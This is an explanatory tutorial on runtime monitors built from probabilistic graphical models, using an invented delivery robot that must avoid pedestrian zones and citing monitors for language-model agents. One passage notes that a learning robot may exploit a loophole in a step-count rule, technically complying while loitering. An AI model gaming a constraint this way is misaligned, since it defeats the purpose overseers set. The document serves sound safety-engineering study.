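# Probabilistic graphical models for monitoring learning systems against constraints

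## Monitoring a learning system and the graphical models used for it

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it runs and reports whether the system has broken a stated condition or is likely to break it soon. Engineers have long attached monitors to safety-critical machines and business processes, and researchers now attach them to agents built on language models. A probabilistic graphical model describes how uncertain quantities depend on one another, using a graph with probabilities attached. A monitor that can observe only part of a system can combine such a model with the available readings to infer what state the system is probably in and compute the probability of a violation over the next few steps.

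A delivery robot may keep learning routes from its own trips but must never enter a pedestrian zone. This prohibition is a *constraint*, a stated condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy. Each trip is a *run*, and a run that breaks the constraint is a *violation*. The *state* of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment consists of the values of the variables the model uses to describe them. The monitor receives *observations*, which are often partial and noisy. For example, it may receive a proximity sensor reading but not the reason the robot turned left.

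### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

An alternative to monitoring is to establish before release that the robot never breaks the constraint. Engineers can sometimes prove this for simple systems, but *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015), a theoretical paper on telling random processes apart by their output, notes that proof at design time quickly becomes infeasible for systems with several components and random behaviour. Testing scales better but covers only a sample of possible trips. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a pedestrian zone, a thousand test trips will show no violations about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905), but a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a week will produce about one violation a week.

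Learning adds a second difficulty, because a month after passing its tests the robot no longer chooses routes in quite the same way, and the test results describe only how it chose them on the day. Even without further learning, the surroundings can differ from the test track. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, argue that monitors matter more once a system contains machine-learning components, since uncertainty about what those components will decide adds to the uncertainty about the environment. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, draw on earlier work on auditing to make a similar point about language-model agents, that evaluations before deployment cannot by themselves capture behaviour that keeps changing over long periods of operation.

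*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes runtime verification, the computer-science name for checking a run as it happens, as a lightweight complement to testing and to model checking (exhaustive computation over a mathematical model of the system). Runtime verification is lightweight because it checks only the current run. Testing is still useful because these checks give no assurance about trips that the robot has not made.

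### Detecting a violation and predicting one

In the simplest design, the monitor compares the run so far with the constraint. Alamdari and colleagues define a monitor as a program that maps the history of a system's inputs and outputs to a verdict, and they mostly use three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. For the robot, the verdict stays at "neither yet" while the robot keeps out of the zones and switches to "violated" when its wheels cross a boundary. This design detects a violation only after it happens. Detection helps an operator stop the robot from going further and find out what went wrong, but by then the robot is already among pedestrians.

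A monitor can report a likely violation earlier if it predicts what the system will do. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on combining language models with runtime verification, contrasts classical monitoring, which checks the observed run, with predictive monitoring, which anticipates likely future events and estimates the probability of a violation. Predictive monitoring needs a way to forecast, so *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) includes a model of the system's dynamics in its definition of the task.

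The quantity to compute is the *risk*, the probability of a violation within the *horizon*, which is a fixed number of future steps. For a horizon of h steps:

risk = P(the run breaks the constraint within the next h steps | the run so far)

The vertical bar means "given". Skurka and colleagues use this definition and note that engineers usually multiply the probability by the severity of the harm, but here risk means the probability alone. The predictive monitor of Alamdari and colleagues computes something slightly more general, the probability that a chosen pattern of verdicts appears over the current step and the next k steps.

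A monitor can also predict without probabilities. The monitor in *Predictive Varanus* (2026) follows a rover whose mission is to inspect a set of waypoints. When the rover detects hazardous radiation, the monitor declares the completion and coverage requirements false two events before the rover aborts the mission, assuming that the rover behaves as its model describes. The computation takes only 1.84 milliseconds per event. But this kind of monitor can predict failure only once it is inevitable. A delivery robot that has started to try shortcuts may well go back to its usual streets, so such a monitor would give no warning until very late. A monitor that computes a probability can warn earlier, but it will sometimes warn about runs that would have ended well.

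The two tasks are harder to separate when the system is only partially observed. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) calls a stream of observations unsafe if the probability that the system is *now* in an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. This definition concerns only the present, but the monitor still needs a probabilistic model because it can't observe the state directly. Some monitors of this kind come with guarantees. The one in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* raises an alarm with probability 1, and within a short expected time, if the behaviour is faulty, and probably raises none if the behaviour is correct.

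*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* raises an objection that applies to any risk figure. If the system is an unknown random process, the probability that the current run will satisfy the constraint is undefined unless one assumes that the system was drawn at random from a known collection. This assumption is unrealistic because engineers design their systems rather than selecting them at random. The monitors in that paper therefore issue a true-or-false verdict with a level of confidence in it. Graphical-model monitors instead assume a particular model of the system. Their risk figures describe that model and apply to the robot only to the extent that the model fits it.

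### Factorisation and what it saves

Suppose a description of the robot uses n variables, x₁ to xₙ. A complete probabilistic model specifies their joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values. If each variable has two possible values, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Because the probabilities sum to one, the modeller must supply 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is about a trillion for forty variables.

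A graphical model replaces the single large table by many small ones. In the directed kind, every variable is a node, and arrows lead to it from its *parents*, the variables on which it directly depends. The arrows must not form a loop. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

*Model-based machine learning* (Bishop, 2013) starts from the observation that some factorisation of this form always exists. For any three variables, P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b). A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables therefore places no restriction on the distribution, and restrictions come only from missing arrows. Deleting the arrow from a to c shrinks the last factor to P(c | b), which means that a and c are *conditionally independent* given b. Once the value of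 b is known, learning a does not change the probability of c.

For the robot, let a be dirt on the camera lens, b an error in its estimate of its own position, and c a wrong turn. Under the shorter formula, dirt causes wrong turns only through the position error. This could be false, because a dirty lens might also hide a street sign. In that case, the model should include an arrow from a to c.

If all three variables are binary, the full version needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 numbers and the shorter one needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, a small saving. A chain of ten binary variables, each with only its predecessor as parent, needs 19 numbers, compared with 1,023 for the full table. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) gives the general rule that if the number of parents per variable is bounded, the number of parameters grows linearly with the size of the network, while the joint table grows exponentially.

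Networks in actual use also need far fewer numbers than a full joint table. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) works through a printer troubleshooting network, adapted from Windows 95, with 24 two-valued variables. The joint table has 16,777,216 entries, while the network needs 95 numbers. ALARM, a network designed to issue alarm messages in patient monitoring, has 37 variables, 46 arrows and 509 parameters, according to the *Bayesian Network Repository* of bnlearn, a software package for such models. If all 37 variables had two values, a full table would need 2³⁷ − 1 numbers, about 137 billion. The actual table would be larger because several variables, including blood pressure, take three values in bnlearn's *ALARM monitoring system (synthetic) data set*.

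The number of variables is a poor guide to the number of parameters, though. The same repository lists a network called BARLEY that looks not much larger than ALARM, with 48 variables and 84 arrows, but it has 114,005 parameters. A variable's table needs a separate row for every combination of its parents' values, so a few variables with several parents and many possible values can account for most of the total. Someone has to obtain all these parameters from experts or recorded runs, and a monitor that uses poor estimates will compute inaccurate risks.

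### From the Bayesian network to the Markov decision process

The directed model described so far is a *Bayesian network*. It suits a single case at a single moment and does not represent the passage of time. ALARM, for instance, connects 8 diagnoses to 16 findings through 13 intermediate variables, and a program can use it to reason backwards from the findings to the probabilities of the diagnoses.

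A *dynamic Bayesian network* repeats the same variables at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next. It can therefore represent change over time, such as a position error now making a position error a second later more likely. The modeller writes one set of probability tables for the first step and another for the transition from each step to the next. The second set is reused for every transition, so a run of a thousand steps needs no more numbers than a run of two. This reuse assumes that the dependencies stay the same during the run, which is doubtful for a system that learns.

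A *Markov chain* is a dynamic Bayesian network with a single variable per step, the state, which holds everything the model describes at that step. This makes the dynamics simpler to write down, as a table of transition probabilities between states. It is also easy to mark a violation with an *absorbing state*, which the system never leaves after entering. Drawings of Markov chains look like those of Bayesian networks, but their nodes are usually states rather than variables. For a state with three possible values followed over ten steps, an unrestricted joint table needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while a Markov chain needs 8, two for the first step and two for each row of the transition table. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a Markov chain to predict violations by language-model agents.

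The chain is this compact because of the *Markov property*, the assumption that the next state depends on the past only through the present state. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the robot tends to try shortcuts after three late deliveries in a row, a state that records only its location breaks the property. Adding a count of recent late deliveries restores it, but creates more states and more transition probabilities to estimate.

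A monitor can use a plain Markov chain only if it can read the state. A *hidden Markov model* keeps the chain but allows for states that the monitor can't observe. Each state has a probability distribution over the observations it produces, and each observation depends only on the state at the same step. Bishop notes that speech recognition has long used this model, with the sound as the observation.

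Hidden Markov models were first used in monitoring to handle missing data. Stoller and colleagues wanted to reduce the overhead of monitoring a program by switching the monitor off for stretches of time. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) counts their work among the earliest on partial observability in runtime verification. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) explains that the program's events correct the estimate of its state while the monitor is on, and that the transition probabilities alone update the estimate while it is off. Later researchers used the same kind of model to predict how a run might continue.

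Unlike the models so far, a *Markov decision process* can leave some events without a probability. In each state one or more actions are available, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state for each action, but not the probability that the system takes that action. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses such a model for an aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The accuracy of the aircraft's perception module has known probabilities. There is no precise data on how the vehicle moves, so the model lists its movements only as possibilities, and the monitor assumes the worst pattern of choices. If every state has exactly one action, the model is a Markov chain. The paper's definition also includes noisy observations, and many other authors would call the result a *partially observable* Markov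 decision process.

Undirected graphical models, also known as Markov random fields, have links without arrows. Their joint distribution is a product of non-negative functions over groups of linked variables, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They suit symmetrical relations, such as that between neighbouring cells of a map. The steps of a run are ordered in time, so directed models are the natural choice for modelling it.

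### The delivery robot as a hidden Markov model

The robot needs a model small enough to calculate with by hand. All its numbers are invented, and no real robot stands behind them.

At each step the robot is in one of three modes. In *Nominal* it follows established routes. In *Drifting* its learning has led it to try shortcuts. *Violated* means that it has entered a pedestrian zone. This last mode is absorbing, and the monitor observes it at once, for instance by comparing the robot's position with a map. Nominal and Drifting are hidden. The robot moves between the modes with these probabilities per step:

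| From | To Nominal | To Drifting | To Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drifting | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor infers the hidden mode from a proximity signal, which fires when the robot passes close to people or obstacles. At each step, the signal fires with probability 0.10 if the mode is Nominal and 0.60 if it is Drifting. The model also needs a probability for each mode at the first step, which depends on what the operator knows when the run begins.

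The table implies that a spell in Nominal lasts 20 steps on average (1 divided by 0.05), and a spell in Drifting only about 3.3 (1 divided by 0.30). Two thirds of spells in Drifting end in a violation (0.20 divided by 0.30). A useful monitor therefore has only a few steps to detect the change of mode, and its evidence is weak. The signal is six times as likely to fire in Drifting as in Nominal, but the robot spends far more time in Nominal, so a single firing may well be a false alarm. Because Violated is reachable from both other modes and has no exit, the risk of violation over an unlimited run is always 1, so the risk is useful to the operator only when computed over a finite horizon.

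The hidden mode represents learning only crudely. The robot can switch to a different way of behaving and back, but the numbers in the table stay fixed. If further learning made drifting three times as frequent, the first row would be wrong, and nothing in the model would correct it.

### The parts of a monitor in working order

The *constraint* comes first because it determines what the model has to describe. "Never enter a pedestrian zone" must be expressed as an event that a program can recognise, here the arrival in Violated. For a language-model agent, this takes an additional component. Alamdari and colleagues' system first uses a labeller to turn the agent's text into statements that are true or false at each step, then checks the constraint.

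For the robot, the *model* consists of the transition table, the two signal probabilities and the starting probabilities. An engineer may write it down from knowledge of the system or estimate it from recorded runs.

*Inference* happens while the robot is moving. After each observation, the monitor uses filtering to update its *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible present states. It then computes the risk from the belief. Junges and colleagues do this by multiplying the probability of each possible state, given the observations, by the risk of that state and adding the results. If a transition probability in the model is wrong, the computed risk will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

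The last part is the *alarm*, which the monitor raises when the risk passes the *alarm threshold*. Some systems set a limit on the probability of staying safe instead. *ProbGuard* intervenes when that probability falls below the limit, so a limit of 0.9 corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.1. A low threshold produces alarms on harmless trips, while a high one causes the monitor to miss some violations. Skurka and colleagues treat this balance as a central difficulty of monitoring under uncertainty. The alarm may also start a fallback. For example, the aircraft breaks off its landing and goes around, and the delivery robot can stop and wait for an operator.

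## Expressing a constraint as an event in the model

In the three-mode robot model, entering the Violated mode already represents a violation. Most constraints take more work to express as events, particularly if they depend on what happened several steps ago.

### Constraints as sets of permitted runs

One can define a constraint as the set of system runs it permits. Skurka and colleagues define it as a subset φ of Σ*, where Σ is the set of states and Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of states. A run satisfies the constraint if it belongs to φ. Katoen's lecture slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2018) instead use infinite runs, which suit systems with no planned end, and describe each state only by the statements that are true in it. "Never enter a pedestrian zone" is then the set of all runs in which "inside a zone" is false at every step.

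Many such sets are useless to a monitor because no step of the run can establish a violation. For example, a monitor can never report a violation of "the robot eventually returns to the depot", because the robot may still come back however long it has been away. A *safety property* avoids this problem because every run that violates it has a beginning that no continuation can repair, which Katoen calls a *bad prefix*. *Automata-based properties* (Parker, 2011) gives the example of a rule that a red light must always be immediately preceded by an amber one. The prefix is bad as soon as red follows green. Adding a deadline to the depot rule makes it a safety property too, but someone has to choose the deadline.

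### Three ways to mark a violation

The simplest way to express a constraint is to list *forbidden states*. A run breaks the constraint if it visits any of them. This is enough whenever you can tell from the current state alone whether the constraint is broken. *ProbGuard* mostly uses constraints of this form.

In a Bayesian network, a constraint is naturally expressed as a *violation variable* V. Its parents are the variables that determine whether the constraint is violated, and its probability table contains only zeros and ones. Suppose a robot must not travel fast within one metre of a person. V is 1 if "fast" and "person close" are both true, and 0 otherwise. The constraint fixes every entry in the table, so none has to be estimated, and all the uncertainty about V comes from its parents. If the robot is fast with probability 0.3, and a person is close in 10% of those cases, the probability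 of a violation is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

Neither device alone gives the risk over several steps, because a robot that enters the zone may have left again by the end of the horizon. Making Violated an *absorbing state*, which a run can never leave, solves this. Being in Violated after h steps is then the same event as having violated the constraint at some time within h steps. In the robot's transition table, a run that starts in Drifting enters the zone at the first step with probability 0.20 and at the second with probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the risk over two steps is 0.34. If the zone were an ordinary state that the robot always left at the next step, the probability of *being* in it after two steps would be only 0.14.

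An engineer can convert one form into another. Removing the exits from the forbidden states makes them absorbing. Similarly, a dynamic Bayesian network can include a variable "violated so far", which is 1 if V is 1 now or if the variable was already 1, so it stays 1 after the first violation.

### Rules that need a memory

A second constraint might allow the robot at most three consecutive steps within one metre of the zone. Two robots can stand at the same spot near the zone, one having just arrived and the other having been there for three steps. One more step within one metre breaks the rule only for the robot that arrived earlier. A list of forbidden positions cannot express this constraint, so the state has to include a count of consecutive steps spent within that distance.

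A *finite automaton* supplies the count. It is a small machine with a fixed set of internal states, which reads the run one step at a time and changes its internal state according to what is true at that step. Many practical rules have the form "whenever A occurs, B must follow within K steps", and a countdown automaton handles all of them:

| Present state | If B holds now | If A holds now without B | If neither holds now |
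|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Waiting, K steps left | Idle |
| Waiting, i steps left (i > 1) | Idle | Waiting, i − 1 steps left | Waiting, i − 1 steps left |
| Waiting, 1 step left | Idle | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton has K + 2 states. One countdown is enough even if A occurs again during the wait, because a B that meets the earliest deadline also meets the later ones.

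The three-step rule fits this pattern if A means "within one metre", B means "further away" and K is 3. The countdown starts at three when the robot comes close to the zone. It falls to one after two more close steps, and a fourth consecutive close step leads to Violated.

Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. The countdown automaton defined in *ProbGuard* has an extra waiting state with 0 steps left, from which B still leads back to Idle. It therefore accepts B one step after the deadline and would allow the robot four consecutive steps near the zone. The extra step hardly matters for a driving rule with a limit of 100 steps, but it lengthens the limit by half for the paper's emergency-stop rule, which allows two steps of 100 milliseconds.

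### Joining the automaton to the Markov chain

To predict violations, the monitor runs the automaton and the Markov chain together. Each state of the joined model, called the *product*, is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the chain and q that of the automaton. The chain moves with its usual probabilities, and the automaton follows:

P((s, q) → (s′, q′)) = P(s → s′) if q′ is the automaton's next state after reading s′, and 0 otherwise.

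Because the automaton is deterministic, every run of the chain corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. Parker and Katoen both derive from this that the probability that the system satisfies the constraint is 1 minus the probability that the product reaches a state in which the automaton has registered a violation.

Parker's example is a process that retries until it succeeds, where each attempt fails with probability 1/99. The constraint allows at most two failures. The chain and the automaton have four states each, but only 12 of the 16 state pairs matter, since nothing after the third failure can change the verdict. The probability of a third failure is (1/99)³, or about one in 970,000.

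For the robot, assume for the moment that the chain has only two states, Away and Near, with invented probabilities. From Away it moves to Near with probability 0.1, and from Near it stays in Near with probability 0.6. The automaton has five states, so there are ten pairs. Four are impossible, because the automaton is idle exactly when the robot is away. The two pairs that contain Violated can share one absorbing state, which leaves five:

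| From | If the robot is away next | If the robot is near next |
|---|---|---|
| Away, idle | Away, idle: 0.9 | Near, 3 left: 0.1 |
| Near, 3 left | Away, idle: 0.4 | Near, 2 left: 0.6 |
| Near, 2 left | Away, idle: 0.4 | Near, 1 left: 0.6 |
| Near, 1 left | Away, idle: 0.4 | Violated: 0.6 |

The risk over the next three steps is 0.6³ = 0.216 for a robot that has just come near and 0.6 for a robot with one step left, even though both are in the same state of the chain.

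Restoring the hidden modes Nominal and Drifting gives four chain states and 20 pairs. Of the pairs that remain possible, two have the robot away and six have it near. One absorbing state covers violations, so the product has nine states. If entering the zone should count as a violation by itself, it can lead to the same absorbing state, or to a tenth state if the operator wants to know which rule the robot broke.

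The larger model needs no additional data because the product copies its probabilities from the chain. Copying them relies on the Markov property. If a robot that has stayed near the zone for two steps is usually stuck there, 0.6 is too low for its chance of staying, and the engineer should estimate a separate probability for each count.

Tracking several rules at once requires more states. Two countdowns with limits of 100 and 200 steps have 102 and 202 states, and a model that tracks both may need up to 20,604 combinations for every state of the chain. Using a separate product for each rule avoids this multiplication, but it gives only the risk of each violation. These individual risks can be used to bound the risk of at least one violation, but not to compute it exactly.

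*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) also applies the construction to automata that leave some choices open and have unknown parameters in their transition probabilities. The quantity to compute is then the *maximum* probability of reaching a bad state over all ways of making the choices.

### Choosing the states with yes-or-no questions

The chain in these examples has a handful of states, but a real robot's state includes its position, speed, battery level and much else. An *abstraction* maps these detailed states to the few states in the model. One systematic way to build one is *predicate abstraction*, which goes back to Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997). The engineer chooses yes-or-no questions (predicates) about the system and treats all detailed states with the same answers as a single abstract state. Graf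 and Saidi used a theorem prover to work out which abstract states can follow one another. A monitor that learns from recorded runs instead counts the transitions between abstract states in those runs.

*Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* notes that n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. If the robot's predicates are "inside the zone", "within one metre of the zone", "running late" and "carrying a parcel", there are 16 combinations. A robot inside the zone cannot also be more than a metre from it, so four of these are impossible and 12 remain. An engineer can rule out impossible transitions in the same way. Even so, twenty predicates allow over a million combinations, and most would probably never occur in the recorded runs.

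### When the abstraction drops something relevant

Using few predicates keeps the model small but can destroy the Markov property. Merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys it, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024). *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) states that the property is kept exactly when all states merged into one group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The paper's example is a weather chain for the Land of Oz, in which rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because nice weather is equally likely to follow either.

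The robot fails this test if an engineer keeps only the predicate "has entered the zone", which merges Nominal and Drifting into a single state, Outside. The probability of entering the zone at the next step is 0 from Nominal and 0.20 from Drifting, and no single number can replace both. For a robot that starts in Nominal and has stayed outside so far, the probability of entering is 0 at the first step, 0.010 at the second and about 0.017 at the third, and it keeps rising towards 0.031. The probability of entering therefore depends on how long the run has lasted, which the merged state does not record.

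An engineer who estimates the transition probability from long recorded runs will get about 0.03. The monitor will then report the same risk for a robot following its established routes as for one trying shortcuts. That figure is too high for the first robot and less than a sixth of the correct value for the second.

Adding a record of recent steps may not fully correct the error. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) gives an example of a merged chain for which no fixed length of memory is enough. The robot's Outside state is another such case, although the error there becomes small after about ten steps. A hidden Markov model is usually better because it keeps the missing variable and lets the monitor infer it.

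True-or-false predicates can easily leave out how much time has passed. *ProbGuard* has a household rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and its predicates are "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "time limit reached". The predicates have the same values after one minute away as after nine, whereas a countdown would show that the limit is much closer in the second case.

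### Rules that the system may break

Some rules describe what usually happens and have exceptions. *Markov logic networks* represent them by attaching a weight to each rule, as Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, proposed. The rules are logical formulas with variables, such as "if crossing c is crowded, the robot waits at c". Inserting each actual crossing for c produces one copy of the rule per crossing. A *possible world* x says which of the basic statements ("crossing 4 is crowded") are true, and its probability is

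P(x) ∝ exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ(x) is the number of its copies that are true in x. The symbol ∝ means that dividing by a constant makes the probabilities of all worlds sum to one. The result is an undirected graphical model that links statements appearing in the same copy of a rule. If the crossing rule has weight 2, a world that breaks it at two crossings is e⁴ (about 55) times less probable than one that never breaks it, other things being equal.

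The probability of breaking a rule has to be calculated from the rule's weight, which is easy to mistake for a probability itself. Suppose there is one crossing and the only rule is that the robot waits when the crossing is crowded. There are four possible worlds, because the crossing may or may not be crowded and the robot may or may not wait. Richardson and Domingos calculate that the world that breaks the rule has probability 1/(3eʷ + 1), which is about 0.043 for w = 2. With the same weight, the probability that the robot fails to wait when the crossing is crowded is about 12 per cent.

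If we add a rule with weight 1 that the robot does *not* wait at crowded crossings, the robot breaks the original rule 27 per cent of the time at those crossings, even though that rule's weight is still 2. Rules that share variables interact, so a rule's weight alone doesn't determine the probability that the robot breaks it. Richardson and Domingos suggest specifying how often each rule should hold instead, and having a program find weights that fit.

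Markov logic networks' tolerance for conflicting rules is useful when several people write the rules. If the two statements about crossings were hard rules, they would together imply that no crossing is ever crowded. When Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers for rules about a university department, the combined set of 96 formulas was inconsistent, so in ordinary logic any statement would have followed from it. ShieldAgent, a guard for language-model agents, also uses Markov logic networks.

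Raising a rule's weight towards infinity turns it from a soft rule into a hard one, and worlds that break it get probability zero. A constraint that is being monitored should not be made hard in this way. If an engineer gives "never enter a pedestrian zone" infinite weight, the robot cannot enter one in the model, and the computed risk will always be zero. The *definition* of the violation variable, "V is true exactly when the robot is inside a zone", may have infinite weight. The model must leave V free to be true so that the monitor can compute its probability.

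A rule's weight also differs from its importance. If an engineer learns the weights from recorded runs, a serious prohibition that the robot often breaks will get a low weight. The choice of alarm threshold should reflect how much a violation matters.

### Constraints that nobody can measure, and rules that miss the point

All of these constructions assume that someone can tell whether a run broke the constraint, though the monitor itself need not be able to. Skurka and colleagues define constraints on the true states, such as the actual distance between an aircraft and a ground vehicle, while their monitor receives only perceived positions. A model can relate perceived positions to the constraint if the recorded runs contain the true values, for instance because a simulator produced them.

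"Never frighten a pedestrian" is harder to model. If nobody can establish, even afterwards, which runs frightened someone, there are no examples from which to estimate the probability of fright and no way to check the alarms. An engineer can still add a "frightened" variable to the network and fill in its probability table, but the risk the monitor reports will follow from the numbers the engineer chose.

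A measurable rule can still fail by permitting what it was meant to prevent. The limit of three consecutive steps near the zone was presumably meant to keep the robot from loitering there. A robot that repeatedly spends three steps near the zone and then one step away never breaks the rule, yet it is near the zone three quarters of the time. If the operator penalises violations during learning, the robot may well learn this pattern.

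A better rule would allow at most three near steps in any ten consecutive ones, but it needs more memory. A direct encoding records which of the last nine steps were near the zone. There are 130 such patterns with at most three near steps, whereas the original rule needed only four states, one idle and three for the countdown.

For many harms, an imperfect but measurable proxy seems better than no monitor. For example, a monitor can use an unattended stove as a proxy for fire. Fires are too rare for an engineer to estimate their probability from a few dozen recorded runs, but unattended stoves are common and easy to detect, and someone can still switch off the stove before a fire starts.

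But the monitor then predicts breaches of the proxy. It will raise alarms about pots that would have simmered harmlessly for eleven minutes, and it will miss the tea towel that catches fire while the agent is standing in the kitchen. To turn its output into a risk of fire, one needs two further probabilities:

P(fire) = P(fire | breach) × P(breach) + P(fire | no breach) × P(no breach)

If the risk of a breach is 0.14, one breach in 500 leads to a fire, and one run in 100,000 leads to a fire without a breach, then the risk of fire is about 0.0003. The last two figures have to come from data about actual fires, such as insurance records, because the runs used to train the monitor include hardly any fires. There may be no such records for fright, in which case the operator can only use reasoning to judge whether the proxy is close enough.

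## Computing the risk of a violation from what the monitor observes

At every step, the delivery robot's monitor computes the risk of a violation within the next three steps. A table lists this risk for each mode the robot could be in. Because the mode is hidden, the monitor averages the risks in the table, weighting them by its belief about the current mode. It computes the belief by working forward through the observations, and the table by working backward from the violation.

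### Updating the belief after each observation

Filtering turns the previous belief into a new one in three operations:

1. *Predict.* Use the transition probabilities to move the old belief forward by one step.
2. *Weight.* Multiply the predicted probability of each state by the probability that this state would produce the new observation.
3. *Normalise.* Divide by the total, so that the belief sums to one again.

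As a formula, where s is the old state and s′ the new one:

new belief(s′) = P(observation | s′) × Σₛ belief(s) × P(s, s′) ÷ total

Suppose the operator knows that the robot starts in Nominal. Prediction gives 0.95 for Nominal and 0.05 for Drifting. The signal then fires, which has probability 0.10 in Nominal and 0.60 in Drifting. Multiplying each state's predicted probability by its signal probability gives 0.095 and 0.030. Dividing by their total, 0.125, gives a belief of 0.76 in Nominal and 0.24 in Drifting.

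At the next step the signal fires again:

| | Nominal | Drifting | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |
| After prediction | 0.746 | 0.206 | 0.048 |
| Probability of the observation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Product | 0.0746 | 0.1236 | 0 |
| New belief | 0.376 | 0.624 | 0 |

The prediction gives Violated a probability of 0.048, but the monitor would have detected a violation immediately, so weighting by the observation sets this probability to zero. The probability of Drifting rises from 0.24 to 0.62.

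Silence is evidence too. If the signal stays quiet at the third step, the same arithmetic lowers the belief in Drifting to 0.33.

This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent given the mode. If one group of people walking alongside the robot caused both signals, the second would add very little information, but the monitor would still count it as new evidence. An engineer who expects this should add "people alongside" to the state.

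### Looking ahead from each state

Let r_h(s) be the risk over the next h steps for a robot that is now in state s. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in Violated and 0 elsewhere. For longer horizons, the monitor averages over the possible next states:

r_h(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) × r_{h−1}(s′), with r_h(Violated) = 1 for every h

Starting from h = 1 and working up:

| Steps ahead | Risk from Nominal | Risk from Drifting |
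|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 | 0.10 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.05 × 0.340 = 0.0265 | 0.10 × 0.010 + 0.70 × 0.340 + 0.20 = 0.439 |

None of these figures depends on the observations, so the engineer can compute them before the robot leaves the depot. During the run, the monitor multiplies each figure by the current belief in the corresponding state and adds the results. Before any signal, the risk is 2.7 per cent. After one signal it is 0.76 × 0.0265 + 0.24 × 0.439, about 12.5 per cent, and after two it is 28.4 per cent. If the third step produces no signal, the risk falls to 16.1 per cent.

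Skurka and colleagues show that, if the hidden Markov model is exactly right, the belief-weighted risk has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate based on the observations. The error is measured against the risk that an observer of the true states would compute. The estimate can still be far off for a particular robot. After two signals it is 28.4 per cent, while the correct figure is either 2.7 or 43.9 per cent, depending on the robot's actual mode.

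### Keeping only the most likely state

Reporting only the risk for the most likely mode is an inaccurate shortcut. After one signal, Nominal is still the likelier mode, so the monitor would report 2.7 per cent, about a fifth of the correct value. After the second signal, Drifting becomes likelier, and the monitor would report 43.9 per cent, 1.5 times the correct value.

The error gets worse if the monitor also discards the rest of the belief and starts each update from the mode it picked. One signal raises the probability of Drifting from 0 to 0.24, the monitor picks Nominal, and the next update starts from 0 again. After ten signals in a row, the monitor would report a risk of 2.7 per cent, while full filtering would give about 43 per cent.

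Prevent, an earlier monitoring tool that learns a hidden Markov model from recorded runs, takes a related shortcut. According to Junges and colleagues, it estimates the most likely sequence of states instead of a distribution over the current states, and its estimates are not conservative, so they can understate the risk.

### Long horizons and absorbing chains

Matrices give the same risks more compactly. If the transition table is written as a matrix P, the entry of Pʰ (the product of h copies of P) in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in s′ after h steps when starting from s. Since Violated is absorbing, the entry in row s of its column is r_h(s).

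| Horizon | Risk from Nominal | Risk from Drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.687 |
| 30 | 0.574 | 0.841 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.983 |

At three steps, a drifting robot is about 17 times as likely to violate the constraint as a nominal one. At 100 steps, the two probabilities are nearly the same, so knowing the robot's mode would hardly change the estimated risk.

To see what happens without any time limit, let Q be the part of P that describes moves among the non-absorbing states, here Nominal and Drifting. The *fundamental matrix* is

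N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of steps that the robot spends in one state when it starts from another, counting the starting step. For the robot:

| Start | Expected steps in Nominal | Expected steps in Drifting | Expected steps until violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Drifting | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Multiplying N by the one-step probabilities of entering Violated gives the probability of ever entering it. This probability is 5 × 0.20 = 1 from either mode, so no observation can change it. The expected times to violation differ between the modes, but they average over runs of very different lengths. A robot that has just begun to drift takes 15 steps on average to enter the zone, but has a 44 per cent chance of entering it within three.

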